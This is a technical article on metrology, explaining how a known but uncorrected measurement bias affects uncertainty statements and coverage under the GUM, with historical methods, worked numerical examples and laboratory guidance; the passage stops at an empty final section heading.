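# Known but uncorrected bias in expanded measurement uncertainty

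## Bias, measurement uncertainty and coverage

Measurement uncertainty is the doubt that remains about a quantity's value after measurement. Laboratories usually report it as an interval, the measured value plus or minus some amount. A known bias, by contrast, is an error whose size and direction the laboratory has already determined. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, describe a manufacturer of precision position indicators who knows that they all read about 0.5 % too high, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 % between indicators. The customer's specification allows 1 %. Adjusting the manufacturing process would be expensive and difficult, and correcting every unit might be too, so the manufacturer sells the indicators uncorrected and accounts for the bias in the uncertainty statement.

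The customer still gets indicators that meet the specification. If the spread between them follows a normal distribution, a unit exceeds the 1 % limit only when it lies more than five standard deviations above the average, which happens about three times in ten million. It is harder to choose the figure to print on the data sheet. A figure of ±0.2 %, two standard deviations, describes the spread well but would mislead almost every customer, because almost every unit is off by more than that. Printing ±1 % is safe, but customers could not tell from it that the errors all lie on one side and cluster near 0.5 %.

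### Error, bias and correction

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations that maintains the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM) and the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM). The GUM dates from 1993, and its main text is now JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008).

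The measurand, Y, is the quantity to be measured, and y is its reported value. The definition of the measurand must be complete enough for the required accuracy. JCGM gives the example of the length of a steel bar about one metre long. The definition must state the temperature if the length is needed to the nearest micrometre, but not if it is needed only to the nearest millimetre. The error also depends on the definition. Phillips and colleagues consider a 100 mm part that a factory measures at about 25 °C, although the standard temperature for lengths is 20 °C. For each degree, the part expands 13 µm per metre more than the measuring machine's scale, so the reading is 6.5 µm too long. If the drawing had specified the length at 25 °C, the same reading would be 4.5 µm too short, because the scale's expansion would be the only source of error.

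An error is the reported value minus the value of the measurand, and it has a systematic and a random component. According to JCGM's entry in the VIM, systematic error "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" across repeated measurements, and its causes may be known or unknown. Random error varies unpredictably between repetitions, and its expected value is generally assumed to be zero, according to JCGM.

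In the VIM, JCGM defines bias as an estimate of a systematic error, a narrower meaning than many laboratories use. Here δ is the bias, the systematic part of the error as far as the laboratory knows it, and is positive when the reading is too high. Because δ is an estimate, it has its own uncertainty.

A correction compensates for an estimated systematic effect. JCGM notes that it can be an amount to add, a factor to multiply by, or a value from a table. The GUM uses b for the correction added to a result y, whereas papers on bias use δ for the amount by which y exceeds the true value. So b = −δ, and the corrected result is y − δ, or equally y + b. An indicator that shows 100.5 mm for a true distance of 100 mm has δ = +0.5 mm and b = −0.5 mm. Using δ in place of b in a GUM formula would increase the error from 0.5 mm to 1 mm.

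### Standard uncertainty and the two ways to evaluate it

JCGM insists on distinguishing error from uncertainty. A result can be very close to the measurand and still have a large uncertainty, because nobody can know that it is close. The opposite case, a large error with a small stated uncertainty, is more dangerous. An unrecognised systematic effect can cause this, because it contributes to the error but is not included in the stated uncertainty.

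The formal definition of uncertainty is in dispute. The 2008 text defines it as a parameter that characterises the dispersion of the values reasonably attributable to the measurand. A newer introductory part, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), defines it as the doubt about the true value that remains after measurement. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, 2025) reported a proposal to bring similar wording into the fourth edition of the VIM, but the two working groups responsible could not agree. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the draft that the committee decided in January 2026 to put to a vote keeps the older definition. The choice makes little difference for a known bias, because a shift of known size is neither dispersion nor remaining doubt.

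A standard uncertainty is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation, one of two ways to obtain it, uses the statistics of repeated observations. In a JCGM example, twenty temperature readings average 100.14 °C with a standard deviation of 1.49 °C. Dividing the standard deviation by √20 gives the standard uncertainty of the average, 0.33 °C.

A Type B evaluation uses information other than a statistical analysis of repeated readings, such as a calibration certificate, a handbook, a manufacturer's specification or experience with the instrument. If a certificate gives the uncertainty of a mass standard as 240 µg "at the three standard deviation level", the standard uncertainty is 80 µg. If the source gives only limits, ±a, and no reason to prefer one value between them to another, the convention is to assume a rectangular distribution, in which every value inside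 the limits is equally probable and the standard deviation is a/√3. A Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation, because a standard deviation calculated from ten normally distributed readings is itself uncertain by 24 %, and one calculated from fifty readings is still uncertain by 10 %.

JCGM uses Type A and Type B to classify methods of evaluating uncertainty, so the two types do not correspond to random and systematic error. A laboratory can study a systematic effect by either method. For instance, it can measure a reference standard many times and use statistics to find the bias of its machine.

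When a result is the sum of independent quantities, its combined standard uncertainty, u_c, is the square root of the sum of their squared standard uncertainties. In the GUM's example of a digital voltmeter, repeated readings average 0.928571 V with a Type A standard uncertainty of 12 µV. The manufacturer's accuracy specification works out at ±15 µV, so its Type B standard uncertainty is 15/√3, or 8.7 µV, and the combined figure is √(12² + 8.7²), about 15 µV. The specification limits how far off the voltmeter may be but gives no direction, so the best estimate of the correction is zero and the reported voltage remains 0.928571 V. If a calibration had shown that this voltmeter reads 15 µV high, the best estimate would move to 0.928556 V. A known bias shifts the best estimate, so it does not fit the rule for combining squares, which assumes a standard deviation around that estimate.

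What u_c contains when the bias is known is clearest in a worked case from Phillips and colleagues. An operator checks a measuring machine fifteen times against a reference standard. The readings have a standard deviation of 3.0 µm and their mean is 4.0 µm below the calibrated value, so δ = −4.0 µm. The standard has an uncertainty of 1.5 µm, and all other sources together give 5.0 µm. Then

u_c = √(5.0² + 3.0²/15 + 1.5²) = 5.3 µm.

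The second and third terms are the uncertainty from estimating the bias, and they belong in u_c whether or not the operator applies the correction. The sum does not include the 4.0 µm itself, so u_c is always the standard uncertainty that the result would have if it were corrected.

### Expanded uncertainty and coverage

Customers and regulators often want an interval that is likely to contain the measurand, and one combined standard uncertainty, u_c, either side of the result y is too narrow for that. The result is therefore reported as y ± U, where U = k·u_c is the expanded uncertainty and the coverage factor k is usually between 2 and 3. For a normal distribution, k = 2 gives about 95 % coverage.

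That percentage is the coverage, the proportion of intervals that contain the measurand when someone repeats the same procedure many times. Nominal coverage is the proportion that the laboratory claims. JCGM instead describes coverage as the fraction of the distribution of values attributable to the measurand that lies within the interval. For a corrected result with a normal distribution whose spread is well known, both descriptions give the same 95 %.

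A simple model is enough to study what an uncorrected bias does to coverage:

y = Y + δ + ε.

The bias δ is constant, and ε is random, with a normal distribution of mean zero and standard deviation u. If the laboratory knows δ exactly, the combined standard uncertainty u_c equals u. If it has only an estimate of δ, u_c must also include the uncertainty of that estimate, as it did for the measuring machine.

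Averaging n independent readings gives Y + δ plus the average of n values of ε. The values of ε partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the random part falls from u to u/√n. The bias δ is the same in every reading, so it does not cancel. If the thermometer used for the twenty temperature readings had read half a degree high throughout, their average would also be half a degree too high. The scatter would not change, and neither would the uncertainty of 0.33 °C calculated from it. Only a comparison with something outside the series, such as a reference thermometer, could reveal the bias.

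Whether an effect belongs to δ or to ε depends on what varies between repetitions. For the manufacturer of position indicators, the 0.1 % spread is random because each unit has a different value. A customer who owns one indicator has a single fixed value from that spread, and averaging repeated readings will not remove it. JCGM similarly notes that a "random" component in one measurement can become a "systematic" one when the result is used in another measurement.

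The effect of a bias on coverage depends on its size relative to the uncertainty, expressed by the bias ratio r = |δ|/u_c. If u_c = 1 and δ = 2, then r = 2, and a laboratory that ignores the bias reports y ± 2. This interval contains Y only if the total error, 2 + ε, lies between −2 and +2, which requires ε to lie between −4 and 0. Because ε is normally distributed with mean zero, it is negative half the time and almost never falls below −4, so the coverage is 50 % instead of the 95 % that the laboratory claims. Practically all the intervals that miss Y lie wholly above it, so the errors do not even out over many results.

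For any k and r the coverage of the uncorrected interval is Φ(k − r) − Φ(−k − r), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With k = 2 this gives:

| Bias ratio r | Coverage of y ± 2u_c |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4 % |
| 0.5 | 92.7 % |
| 1 | 84.0 % |
| 2 | 50.0 % |
| 3 | 15.9 % |
| 5 | 0.1 % |

A small bias has little effect on coverage. At r = 0.25 the coverage is still 94.8 %, which is consistent with JCGM's advice that a laboratory may ignore a correction that is insignificant compared with the combined standard uncertainty. For the measuring machine that reads 4.0 µm low, r = 0.76 and coverage would be about 89 %. For the position indicators, at the far end of the table, r = 5 if the spread between units is the only source of uncertainty, and a data sheet specification of ±0.2 % would be correct for about one indicator in 740.

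If the bias is left uncorrected, averaging more readings makes the coverage worse, because it narrows the interval without removing the bias. For the thermometer that reads 0.5 °C high, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C for a single reading, an interval of two standard uncertainties either side of one reading covers the true temperature 94 % of the time. The coverage falls to 69 % for the average of twenty readings and 9 % for the average of a hundred.

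Subtracting the bias restores the stated coverage without widening the interval. In the case with u = 1 and δ = 2, the interval (y − 2) ± 2 is exactly as wide as y ± 2 and covers the measurand 95 % of the time. The GUM procedure assumes that the laboratory has subtracted the bias, but many, including the manufacturer of position indicators, have not done so for reasons of cost or practicality. If the bias stays in the result, the interval around it has to change. It could grow by the full size of the bias, on one side or both, or by a smaller amount. The laboratory needs to know which of these intervals still contains Y as often as it claims.

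## How random and systematic errors were combined before the GUM

Before the GUM, laboratories had no common rule for a bias left uncorrected in a result. They argued mainly about a related case, in which a laboratory can limit a possible bias to ±a but does not know its size or direction. Some formulas later proposed for a known bias δ have the same form as those from this older argument, although a bound gives less information than a known value.

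By the 1970s, metrologists handled random and systematic errors in three ways. Some reported the two parts as separate figures. Others added up the bounds on the systematic errors so that the total would cover the worst case. A third group converted every bound to a standard deviation and combined them all in quadrature (as the square root of the sum of the squares).

### Reporting two figures

In *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems*, Eisenhart (1963) of the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) recommended stating the standard deviation of a measurement process separately from "credible bounds" on its systematic error. He advised against combining the two by addition, in quadrature or in any other way.

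Eisenhart's reason was that one number cannot describe accuracy. He compared a process that has a bias of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.25 with an unbiased process that has a standard deviation of 1. The root-mean-square error is 1 for both, so combining bias and standard deviation in quadrature gives the same result for both. He considered the biased process more accurate for most purposes. If the errors are normally distributed, it produces an error larger than 2 only about twice in 100,000 measurements, compared with 4.6 % of the time for the unbiased process. But the unbiased process is better for a customer who needs errors below 0.5, because 38 % of its errors are that small, compared with 3 % for the biased process.

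A laboratory can calculate a standard deviation from repeated measurements, but it must use judgement to set bounds on a systematic error. An experimenter can be practically certain of extremely wide bounds, but they are useless. With narrower bounds, he can say only that he has found no reason to believe that the error exceeds them. Eisenhart therefore concluded that a laboratory cannot attach a confidence level such as 95 % to the total, except in the rare case where the systematic error is negligible compared with the random error.

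Estimating the standard deviation can also require judgement. Eisenhart quotes the statistician Student, who observed in 1917 that repeated determinations made on one day agree more closely than determinations made on different days. A laboratory that cannot repeat its measurement under a realistic range of conditions has to extrapolate from other data, which Youden, another NBS statistician, called the "paper way" of estimating precision.

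Eisenhart also left out errors that every laboratory shares. If the volt maintained at NBS is slightly wrong, everyone who uses it has the same error, and allowing for it would make their results look less consistent with each other than they are. He advised laboratories to state that their results were in terms of the NBS volt and to leave the allowance to experts who needed it.

Campion, Burns and Williams, of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in the United Kingdom, gave similar advice in a code of practice that NPL first published in 1973. Colclough (1987), in *Two Theories of Experimental Error*, reprints its main recommendations. The code keeps random and systematic uncertainties separate throughout the calculation and expresses each systematic component as a maximum value. For the most accurate measurements, the report gives the corrected mean, the random uncertainty and the systematic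 uncertainty. It also lists the components in enough detail to show which would stay constant if someone repeated the experiment. The code discourages giving a single overall uncertainty. A laboratory that gave one anyway was also to give the separate figures and explain how it had combined them.

### Adding the bounds

Reporting random and systematic errors separately does not settle how to combine several systematic errors with each other. In Eisenhart's example, a man wants to know the total of his 20 outstanding cheques but adds up only the dollars, which gives $312. He allows 50 cents per cheque for the missing cents, which brings his estimate to $322. Each allowance can be wrong by at most 50 cents, so the total can be wrong by at most $10. If the 20 errors are independent and every value between −50 and +50 cents is equally probable, the total error has a 95 % probability of being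 within ±$2.53.

Eisenhart thought $2.53 was a sensible figure for deciding whether to look for a mistake. He also noted that the calculation does not strictly apply, because each rounding error is a fixed number and prices often end in 98 cents. If all 20 cheques did, the errors would have the same sign and would not cancel. The true total would then be $331.60, and the estimate would be $9.60 too low, almost the full $10.

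Colclough, who worked at NPL, based his defence of linear addition on this possibility. When several constant errors affect a result, their values add. The experimenter does not know these values, but they stay the same from one repetition to the next, so Colclough held that there are no frequencies from which to calculate their probabilities. Since all the errors could have the same sign, the only limit he could justify for their sum was the sum of their limits. He admitted that supporters of the traditional distinction between random and systematic error did not always follow this rule, and he cited Eisenhart and the NPL code as examples of the temptation to combine systematic uncertainties in quadrature.

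Colclough also believed that laboratories called too many errors systematic. Suppose a laboratory buys a barometer whose zero is slightly off. The error is the same in every reading, but the purchase was a random draw from all the barometers of that design, so the spread between barometers is a random component. The same applies to results borrowed from other laboratories. If a stranger makes one of the 100 throws used to estimate a die's average score, nobody would treat that throw as a systematic error. Colclough would combine these random components in quadrature and add only what remained constant.

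For a result with both kinds of error, Colclough devised a procedure based on two worst cases. The experimenter shifts the distribution of the random error as far up as the systematic bounds allow, then as far down. For a 95 % level, the limits of the interval are set so that 2.5 % of each shifted distribution lies outside. With systematic bounds of ±3 and a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1, the interval is y ± (3 + 1.96), or about y ± 5. It covers the measurand 97.5 % of the time if the bias is 3, and practically always if the bias is zero. Colclough therefore claimed only that the coverage would be at least 95 %.

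### Abernethy's two formulas

Engineers who tested jet engines needed a single figure for a specification or a contract. Robert Abernethy, of the engine manufacturer Pratt & Whitney, developed rules for them in the early 1970s, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers later adopted these in a 1985 standard. The engineer first estimates a bias limit, B, which the unknown bias is unlikely to exceed. S is the standard deviation of the result, and t is the multiplier for 95 % from Student's t distribution, about 2 for large samples. There are two ways to combine them:

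U = B + t·S, with a claimed coverage of about 99 %,

U = √(B² + (t·S)²), with a claimed coverage of about 95 %.

Both percentages are reasonable if the bias comes from a normal distribution around zero and B is two standard deviations of that distribution. For example, if B = 2S, the bias and the random error each have a standard deviation of S, so the total error has a standard deviation of 1.41S. The first formula gives U = 4S, which is 2.83 standard deviations of the total error and covers 99.5 %. The second gives U = 2.83S, which is two standard deviations and covers 95.4 %. When either B or S is negligible, the two formulas agree and the coverage is about 95 %.

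These figures are averages over many possible biases, most of them well inside the limit and half of them negative. By contrast, if a laboratory has measured its bias as δ = +2S, all its results are too high by that amount. Later schemes kept the form of Abernethy's formulas but replaced the limit B with the size of the known bias. The sum became y ± (k·u_c + |δ|), known in the later literature as SUMUMax, and the root became y ± √(k²·u_c² + δ²), or RSSU. Abernethy's coverage figures do not apply to these intervals, because they depend on a distribution of biases and a known bias has a single value.

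### Combining everything in quadrature

The most radical proposal was to treat every error as random. Wagner, of Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), published a paper in 1969 on treating systematic errors in uncertainty statements. Colclough counts him among several authors who represented all errors by random variables, an approach Colclough named the "randomatic" theory.

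An example with four independent components, each with a bound of ±a, shows how much this changes. Linear addition gives 4a. To combine them in quadrature, the laboratory first needs a standard deviation for each. If it assumes that all values within the bounds are equally probable, the variance of each component is a²/3. The four variances add up to 4a²/3, so

u = √(4a²/3) = 1.15a,

and with k = 2 the expanded uncertainty is about 2.3a. If the assumptions hold, this interval covers 95.7 % of cases, and the linear interval is 73 % wider than it needs to be. But the quadrature interval fails whenever the four errors average more than 0.58a in the same direction. If they are constant, it then fails in every repetition of the experiment.

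The difference grows with the number of components, because the linear total is proportional to n and the quadrature total to √n. For a single component, the quadrature total is larger than the linear one, since k = 2 gives 1.15a and the bound is a.

The result also depends on the assumed distribution. Eisenhart calculated 95 % limits for several possibilities, which for four components are:

| Assumption about each error | 95 % limit for the total |
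|---|---|
| Always at one of its bounds, either sign equally likely | 4.0a |
| Uniform between the bounds | 2.2a |
| Triangular, with its peak at zero | 1.6a |
| Normal, with a equal to two standard deviations | 2.0a |
| Normal, with a equal to three standard deviations | 1.3a |

If each of the four errors is assumed to take one of its extreme values, the 95 % limit is the same as for linear addition, because all four have the same sign one time in eight, more often than the 5 % that the limit allows. Eisenhart preferred the uniform distribution when there were many components of similar size, calling it "probably a wee bit conservative". He considered a normal distribution with *a* equal to three standard deviations ordinarily "much too daring". He therefore accepted the use of probability to combine systematic errors with each other, but refused to combine their total with the standard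 deviation.

Colclough traces one argument for quadrature to Muller's *Some second thoughts on error statements* (1978) and related papers. If two errors e₁ and e₂ affect a result, the square of the total error is e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂. When the product e₁e₂ averages zero, only the squares are left, whatever the origin of the errors. Colclough replied that this average is zero only if at least one of the errors varies around zero, which is the point in dispute. If both errors are constant and equal to 1, the square of the total is 4, but quadrature gives 2.

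### The BIPM enquiry and Recommendation INC-1

The disagreement was hardest on people who had to compare results from different countries. Muller called the lack of uniformity in error statements "a constant source of trouble" for anyone who used or compiled data. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) asked the BIPM to work with the national laboratories toward an agreement. *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (Taylor and Kuyatt, 1994) credits the initiative to Ernest Ambler, the director of NBS and a member of the CIPM.

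The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. The introduction to the GUM records that almost all of them wanted an internationally accepted procedure for arriving at a single total uncertainty, but that they did not agree on the method. The BIPM then invited experts to a working group, which met in October 1980 with members from 11 national laboratories and produced Recommendation INC-1. It has five points:

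1. Laboratories classify the components of uncertainty into categories A and B, which became the GUM's Type A and Type B, and should avoid the term "systematic uncertainty". A detailed report lists every component and the method used for it.
2. An estimated variance, or standard deviation, and the number of degrees of freedom describe each component in category A.
3. For each component in category B, the laboratory estimates a quantity that approximates a variance, "the existence of which is assumed", and treats it like a variance.
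4. The usual method for combining variances gives the combined uncertainty, which the laboratory expresses as a standard deviation.
5. If an application needs a larger overall uncertainty, the laboratory may multiply the combined figure by a factor, but must always state the factor.

INC-1 thus adopted quadrature for all components and kept only one part of the tradition of separate reporting, the list of components. The CIPM approved the recommendation in 1981 and reaffirmed it in 1986, according to NIST, the successor to NBS. In 1985, the committee asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for a detailed guide based on the recommendation, which led to the GUM.

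The five points do not specify a multiplier or a level of coverage, and they give no method for turning a bound into a standard deviation. For that step, Taylor and Kuyatt recommend the usual a/√3 for a uniform distribution, a/√6 for a triangular one and a/3 for a normal one whose bounds contain almost all values. For the four components, these choices give expanded uncertainties of 2.3a, 1.6a and 1.3a at k = 2. Two laboratories could both follow INC-1 and report figures that differ by a factor of 1.7.

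### The argument over "safe" uncertainties

In an annex to the GUM, JCGM defends this approach against older methods designed to produce a "safe" uncertainty, one that would never be too small. Laboratories that used such methods often deliberately overstated the uncertainty, and linear addition served the same aim. JCGM objects that neither overstating nor understating uncertainty is safe for everyone. An uncertainty that is too small leads people to trust a result too much, which can be disastrous. If it is too large, customers may buy more expensive instruments than they need, throw away good products or reject a calibration laboratory that would have been accurate enough.

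JCGM's second objection concerns results that pass from one laboratory to another. Suppose a calibration laboratory has the four components of the earlier example and reports a safe bound of ±4a. Its customer has to turn this into a standard uncertainty and, knowing nothing else, divides by √3 to get 2.3a. Combining the four components in quadrature would have given 1.15a. The safe bound has doubled the standard uncertainty, and the customer cannot tell how much of it is safety margin. JCGM allows users who want more protection to multiply an uncertainty by a factor of their own, but says they should do so only after a realistic evaluation and should state the factor so that others can undo it.

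This argument is strong against hidden margins but weaker against linear addition itself, because it assumes that quadrature gives the realistic value. Colclough had a different purpose. When two primary experiments disagree, physicists need to know whether the cause is a mistake or new physics, so he defined uncertainty as the largest conceivable error of a particular experiment. An interval that was too narrow because the errors did not cancel would then produce a false discrepancy. He accepted that many scientists and industrial users need only a rough estimate and might prefer a simpler method.

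He objected to INC-1 mainly because nobody had observed the distributions it requires. An experimenter who knows only that an error lies between −a and +a may assign equal probability to every value in between, but this reflects the experimenter's ignorance, not how often each value occurs. In other uses, new data would gradually correct such a distribution, but this doesn't happen with systematic errors, because a laboratory that had investigated one statistically would know its value and could subtract it. JCGM answers that probability can equally express a degree of belief, so a fixed but unknown offset can have a distribution too.

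Colclough argued that quadrature would still not be justified if observed frequencies replaced belief. Barometers of the same design have a real distribution of zero errors, but there is no reason for its mean to be zero. He added that many errors can have only one sign and that experimenters leave them uncorrected, often because the error is small enough to tolerate and a reliable correction is hard to estimate. A standard deviation measures spread around the mean, so it does not include an error in the mean itself.

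Pavese (2012), in *Corrections and Input Quantities in GUM-Compliant Models*, raised a similar doubt after two decades of experience with the GUM. He called it a "very strong assumption" that errors average zero after a laboratory has made its corrections, and pointed to the many comparisons in which laboratories' results disagree. These disagreements show that laboratories overlook systematic effects or correct them badly, but linear addition would not necessarily have given the right interval, because a laboratory cannot add a bound for an effect it has not noticed.

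A bias of known size and sign falls outside most of this dispute, because a laboratory can describe it without a distribution or a bound. INC-1 contains no rule for this case, although the NPL code had called for a corrected mean. How a laboratory should treat a known bias was left to the GUM.

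## The GUM's rule that known bias be corrected, and why laboratories depart from it

The GUM (JCGM, 2008) is based on the assumption that a laboratory corrects every significant bias it knows about. Under clause 3.2.3, a laboratory that has recognised and can quantify a systematic effect can apply a correction if the effect is significant "relative to the required accuracy of the measurement". The GUM assumes that the error left after correction has an expected value of zero. In clause 3.2.4, it also assumes that the result has been "corrected for all recognized significant systematic effects" and that the laboratory has made every effort to find them.

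JCGM's example is a voltmeter connected across a high-impedance resistor. The meter draws a little current, which lowers the voltage between its terminals. If the meter's impedance is 99 times that of the circuit, it reads 1 % low. The laboratory can calculate this error from the two impedances and raise the reading to correct it. If the laboratory knows the ratio of the impedances to within 5 %, the correction is uncertain by about 0.05 % of the voltage, and only this 0.05 % contributes to u_c.

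JCGM comes closest to a prohibition in a note to clause 6.3.1, where it writes that enlarging the uncertainty instead of applying a known correction b "should be avoided". It accepts leaving out a significant correction "only in very special circumstances", and warns that evaluating an uncertainty should not be confused with setting a safety limit.

The word "significant" is open to interpretation because JCGM compares the effect with the accuracy the measurement needs in clause 3.2.3, but with the combined standard uncertainty in clause 3.4.4. Suppose the position indicators read only 0.05 % high, with a spread of 0.01 %. The bias is negligible for a customer who allows 1 %, but the bias ratio is still 5, so ±0.02 % would be as misleading as ±0.2 % was for the original indicators. A laboratory that skips a correction because the customer doesn't need the accuracy therefore can't quote the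 corrected result's small uncertainty.

### What a correction achieves

In the GUM's procedure, a correction is one of the quantities in the measurement model. The simplest such model is Y = X + B, where X is the quantity that the instrument indicates and B is the correction. The best estimate of Y comes from the best estimates of X and B, so it is y + b, with

u_c² = u²(y) + u²(b).

A laboratory that reports y alone has in effect set B to zero, although it knows a better value.

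The corrected result is also easier to use in later calculations. A user recovers the standard uncertainty by dividing U by k, which fails if U includes a bias. For example, if an instrument with u_c = 1 reads exactly 2 too high, a laboratory might report y ± 4, where 4 is the sum of 2u_c and the bias. A user who divides 4 by k = 2 gets a standard uncertainty of 2 instead of 1, and can't tell the direction of the bias.

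If the user then adds ten readings, the total is 20 too high. Combining ten standard uncertainties of 2 in quadrature gives 6.3, so the user reports an interval of ±12.6, which contains the true total about 1 % of the time. If the user instead subtracts one reading from another, the bias cancels, and the same calculation gives ±5.7, twice the ±2.8 needed. Correcting the readings would have given about 95 % coverage in both cases and an interval of ±2 instead of ±4 for each single reading.

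### One correction for a whole range

In annex clause F.2.4.5, JCGM discusses a case where correcting every reading may be too expensive. The calibration curve of a temperature sensor gives a different correction b(t) at each temperature t, and the uncertainty may vary with t as well. Users often want a single uncertainty for the whole range. Some laboratories therefore leave the readings uncorrected and replace U with U + b, taking the largest value of each:

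Y(t) = y(t) ± (U_max + b_max).

JCGM accepts that the cost of an individual correction and an individual uncertainty for every temperature may be unacceptable. Its alternative still includes a correction, but uses the same one everywhere. The laboratory proceeds as follows:

1. It averages the correction over the range from t₁ to t₂, b̄ = ∫b(t)dt / (t₂ − t₁), and reports y′(t) = y(t) + b̄ (equation F.7a).
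2. It calculates how far the individual corrections vary around this average, u²(b̄) = ∫(b(t) − b̄)²dt / (t₂ − t₁) (F.7b).
3. It averages u²(b(t)), the variance from determining each correction, over the same range (F.7c).
4. It averages u²(y(t)), the variance from all other sources (F.7d).
5. It adds the three variances, takes the square root to obtain u_c, and multiplies by k (F.7e).

Suppose b rises in a straight line from 0 at the cold end to 1 at the hot end, with u(y) = 0.2 and u(b) = 0.1 throughout. The mean correction is 0.5. The variance of a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 1/12, so

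u_c = √(0.083 + 0.010 + 0.040) = 0.37,

and U = 0.73 for k = 2. With an individual correction at each temperature, the first term would disappear and U would be 2√(0.010 + 0.040) = 0.45. Adding the largest correction to this gives ±1.45, twice the width of the interval with the mean correction.

| Treatment | Half-width | Coverage at the cold end | Coverage in the middle | Coverage at the hot end |
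|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual corrections | 0.45 | 95 % | 95 % | 95 % |
| One mean correction | 0.73 | 85 % | 99.9 % | 85 % |
| No correction, U_max + b_max | 1.45 | almost 100 % | almost 100 % | 98 % |

The mean correction leaves a bias of 0.5 at each end, in opposite directions. Averaged over the whole range, the coverage is 96.5 %, so the method works for someone who measures at all temperatures equally often. Someone who uses the sensor only at the hot end gets 85 % coverage, and nearly all the intervals that miss are too low. JCGM tells laboratories to state clearly that they have used an average correction and what U represents, which this user needs to know.

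The method is most useful when the curve is nearly flat. If b ran only from 0.9 to 1.1, the mean correction would give U = 0.46, almost as small as with individual corrections, and coverage at the ends would be 94 %. The sum U_max + b_max would still be 1.55.

### Reasons for leaving the bias in

NIST's *Treatment of uncorrected bias*, a page of its statistics handbook, notes that corrections can require changes to existing software, and that making them by hand takes time and introduces mistakes. It adds that on a factory floor, correcting a bias may not make economic sense if it doesn't affect the product's commercial value. Taylor and Kuyatt "strongly recommended" corrections to NIST staff, but accepted that limited resources could make them impractical.

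*Using corrections to compensate systematic errors in measuring instruments* (Font Avila, 2026), an article in the bulletin of the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), is mainly about the cost of calibration. A calibration certificate gives an instrument's errors only at the points tested. Font Avila argues that if correction is compulsory, laboratories have to pay for calibration at every value they might use, and some apply for accreditation only at the calibrated values.

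Interpolation avoids much of this cost. UKAS's *The Expression of Uncertainty and Confidence in Measurement* (2022), a guide from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, describes a thermometer calibrated at 15, 20 and 25 °C but used at 23 °C. The laboratory estimates the error at 23 °C from the neighbouring points and adds some uncertainty for the interpolation. This works if the error varies smoothly between the points.

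A bias with an unknown cause is harder to correct, because the laboratory can't tell whether it will be the same next time. Chemists often face this problem because they find the bias by analysing a reference material of known composition, and the samples they receive may behave differently. Suppose a method reports 80 % of the substance in the reference material, and the laboratory divides all its results by 0.8. If the method reports 95 % of the substance in one sample and 70 % in another, the correction makes the first result worse, from 5 % too low to 19 % too high, and the second better, from 30 % too low to 12.5 % too low.

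### When a correction reduces the error

An estimated correction can make a result worse even if the bias is the same in every sample. Suppose the laboratory's estimate of the bias is d, which differs from the true bias δ by a random error with mean zero and standard deviation u_d. The random error ε, with standard deviation u, is independent of the error in d. Without a correction, the total error is δ + ε, and its mean square is

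δ² + u².

If the laboratory subtracts d, the bias cancels, but the error in d takes its place. The mean square is then

u² + u_d².

So the correction reduces the mean squared error only if the bias is larger in magnitude than the standard uncertainty of its correction (|δ| > u_d). This condition doesn't depend on u, so making the readings more precise doesn't change whether the correction helps.

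The measuring machine that reads 4.0 µm low easily meets the condition because the uncertainty of its bias estimate is √(3.0²/15 + 1.5²) = 1.7 µm. If the bias really is 4.0 µm, correcting it reduces the root-mean-square error from 6.4 to 5.3 µm. But if u and u_d are both 1 and the bias is 0.5, the correction increases the error from 1.1 to 1.4.

In practice the laboratory knows d but not δ. On average d² exceeds δ² by u_d², the variance of the error in d. An unbiased estimate of δ² is therefore d² − u_d², and substituting it into the condition gives |d| > 1.4u_d. This is a rough guide, since a single value of d can be far from δ.

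A smaller mean squared error also does not guarantee better coverage. With δ = 0.5, the corrected interval (y − d) ± 2.8 covers the measurand 95 % of the time, whereas the uncorrected interval y ± 2 covers it 92.7 % of the time. An unnecessary correction makes the interval wider than it has to be but keeps the stated coverage true, while omitting a necessary correction can reduce coverage to almost nothing. This is consistent with simulations in which always correcting performs best.

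### Eurachem's criteria and the IUPAC options

Eurachem, a European network of analytical laboratories, turns these considerations into a sequence of decisions in its two-page leaflet *Treatment of an observed bias* (2017). After measuring a bias, the laboratory first decides whether it matters. A small bias is not worth the resources needed to eliminate or correct it. For a larger one, the best solution is to change the method so that the bias disappears. The laboratory considers a correction only if this is impossible or impractical.

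Regulations may then require or forbid a correction. If they do neither, Eurachem recommends correcting if the laboratory can determine the bias reliably and has a correction that suits every type of sample within the scope of the method. It doesn't generally recommend correcting a bias of unknown cause. The correction must also usefully reduce the uncertainty, which means its own uncertainty must be smaller than the component that would arise from leaving the bias uncorrected. If that component is |δ|, this is the mean-squared-error condition.

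Some chemical measurands are defined by the measurement procedure, such as the amount of a metal that a particular acid extracts from soil in an hour. Such a method has zero bias by definition, even if more of the metal remains in the soil. A laboratory can still introduce its own bias by carrying out the procedure badly, so it has to check for this.

Eurachem finds it "difficult to give clear guidance" on a significant bias that stays in the result. It refers to options that the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) published in 1999 for recovery, the fraction of a known amount of substance that a method reports. A laboratory that doesn't correct for recovery can:

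- take no action,
- report the recovery separately, with uncertainties for both the recovery and the result, or
- include the bias in the uncertainty of the result.

Suppose a laboratory finds 8.0 mg/kg of a pesticide, with an expanded uncertainty of 0.5 mg/kg and a recovery of 80 %. The corrected value is 10 mg/kg. If the laboratory takes no action, it reports an interval from 7.5 to 8.5 mg/kg, well below the best estimate. If it also reports the recovery, customers who notice it can make the correction themselves. Including the bias in the uncertainty protects customers who look only at the interval, but the laboratory has to choose a formula, and Eurachem leaves the choice to other literature.

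### Pavese's doubts about corrections

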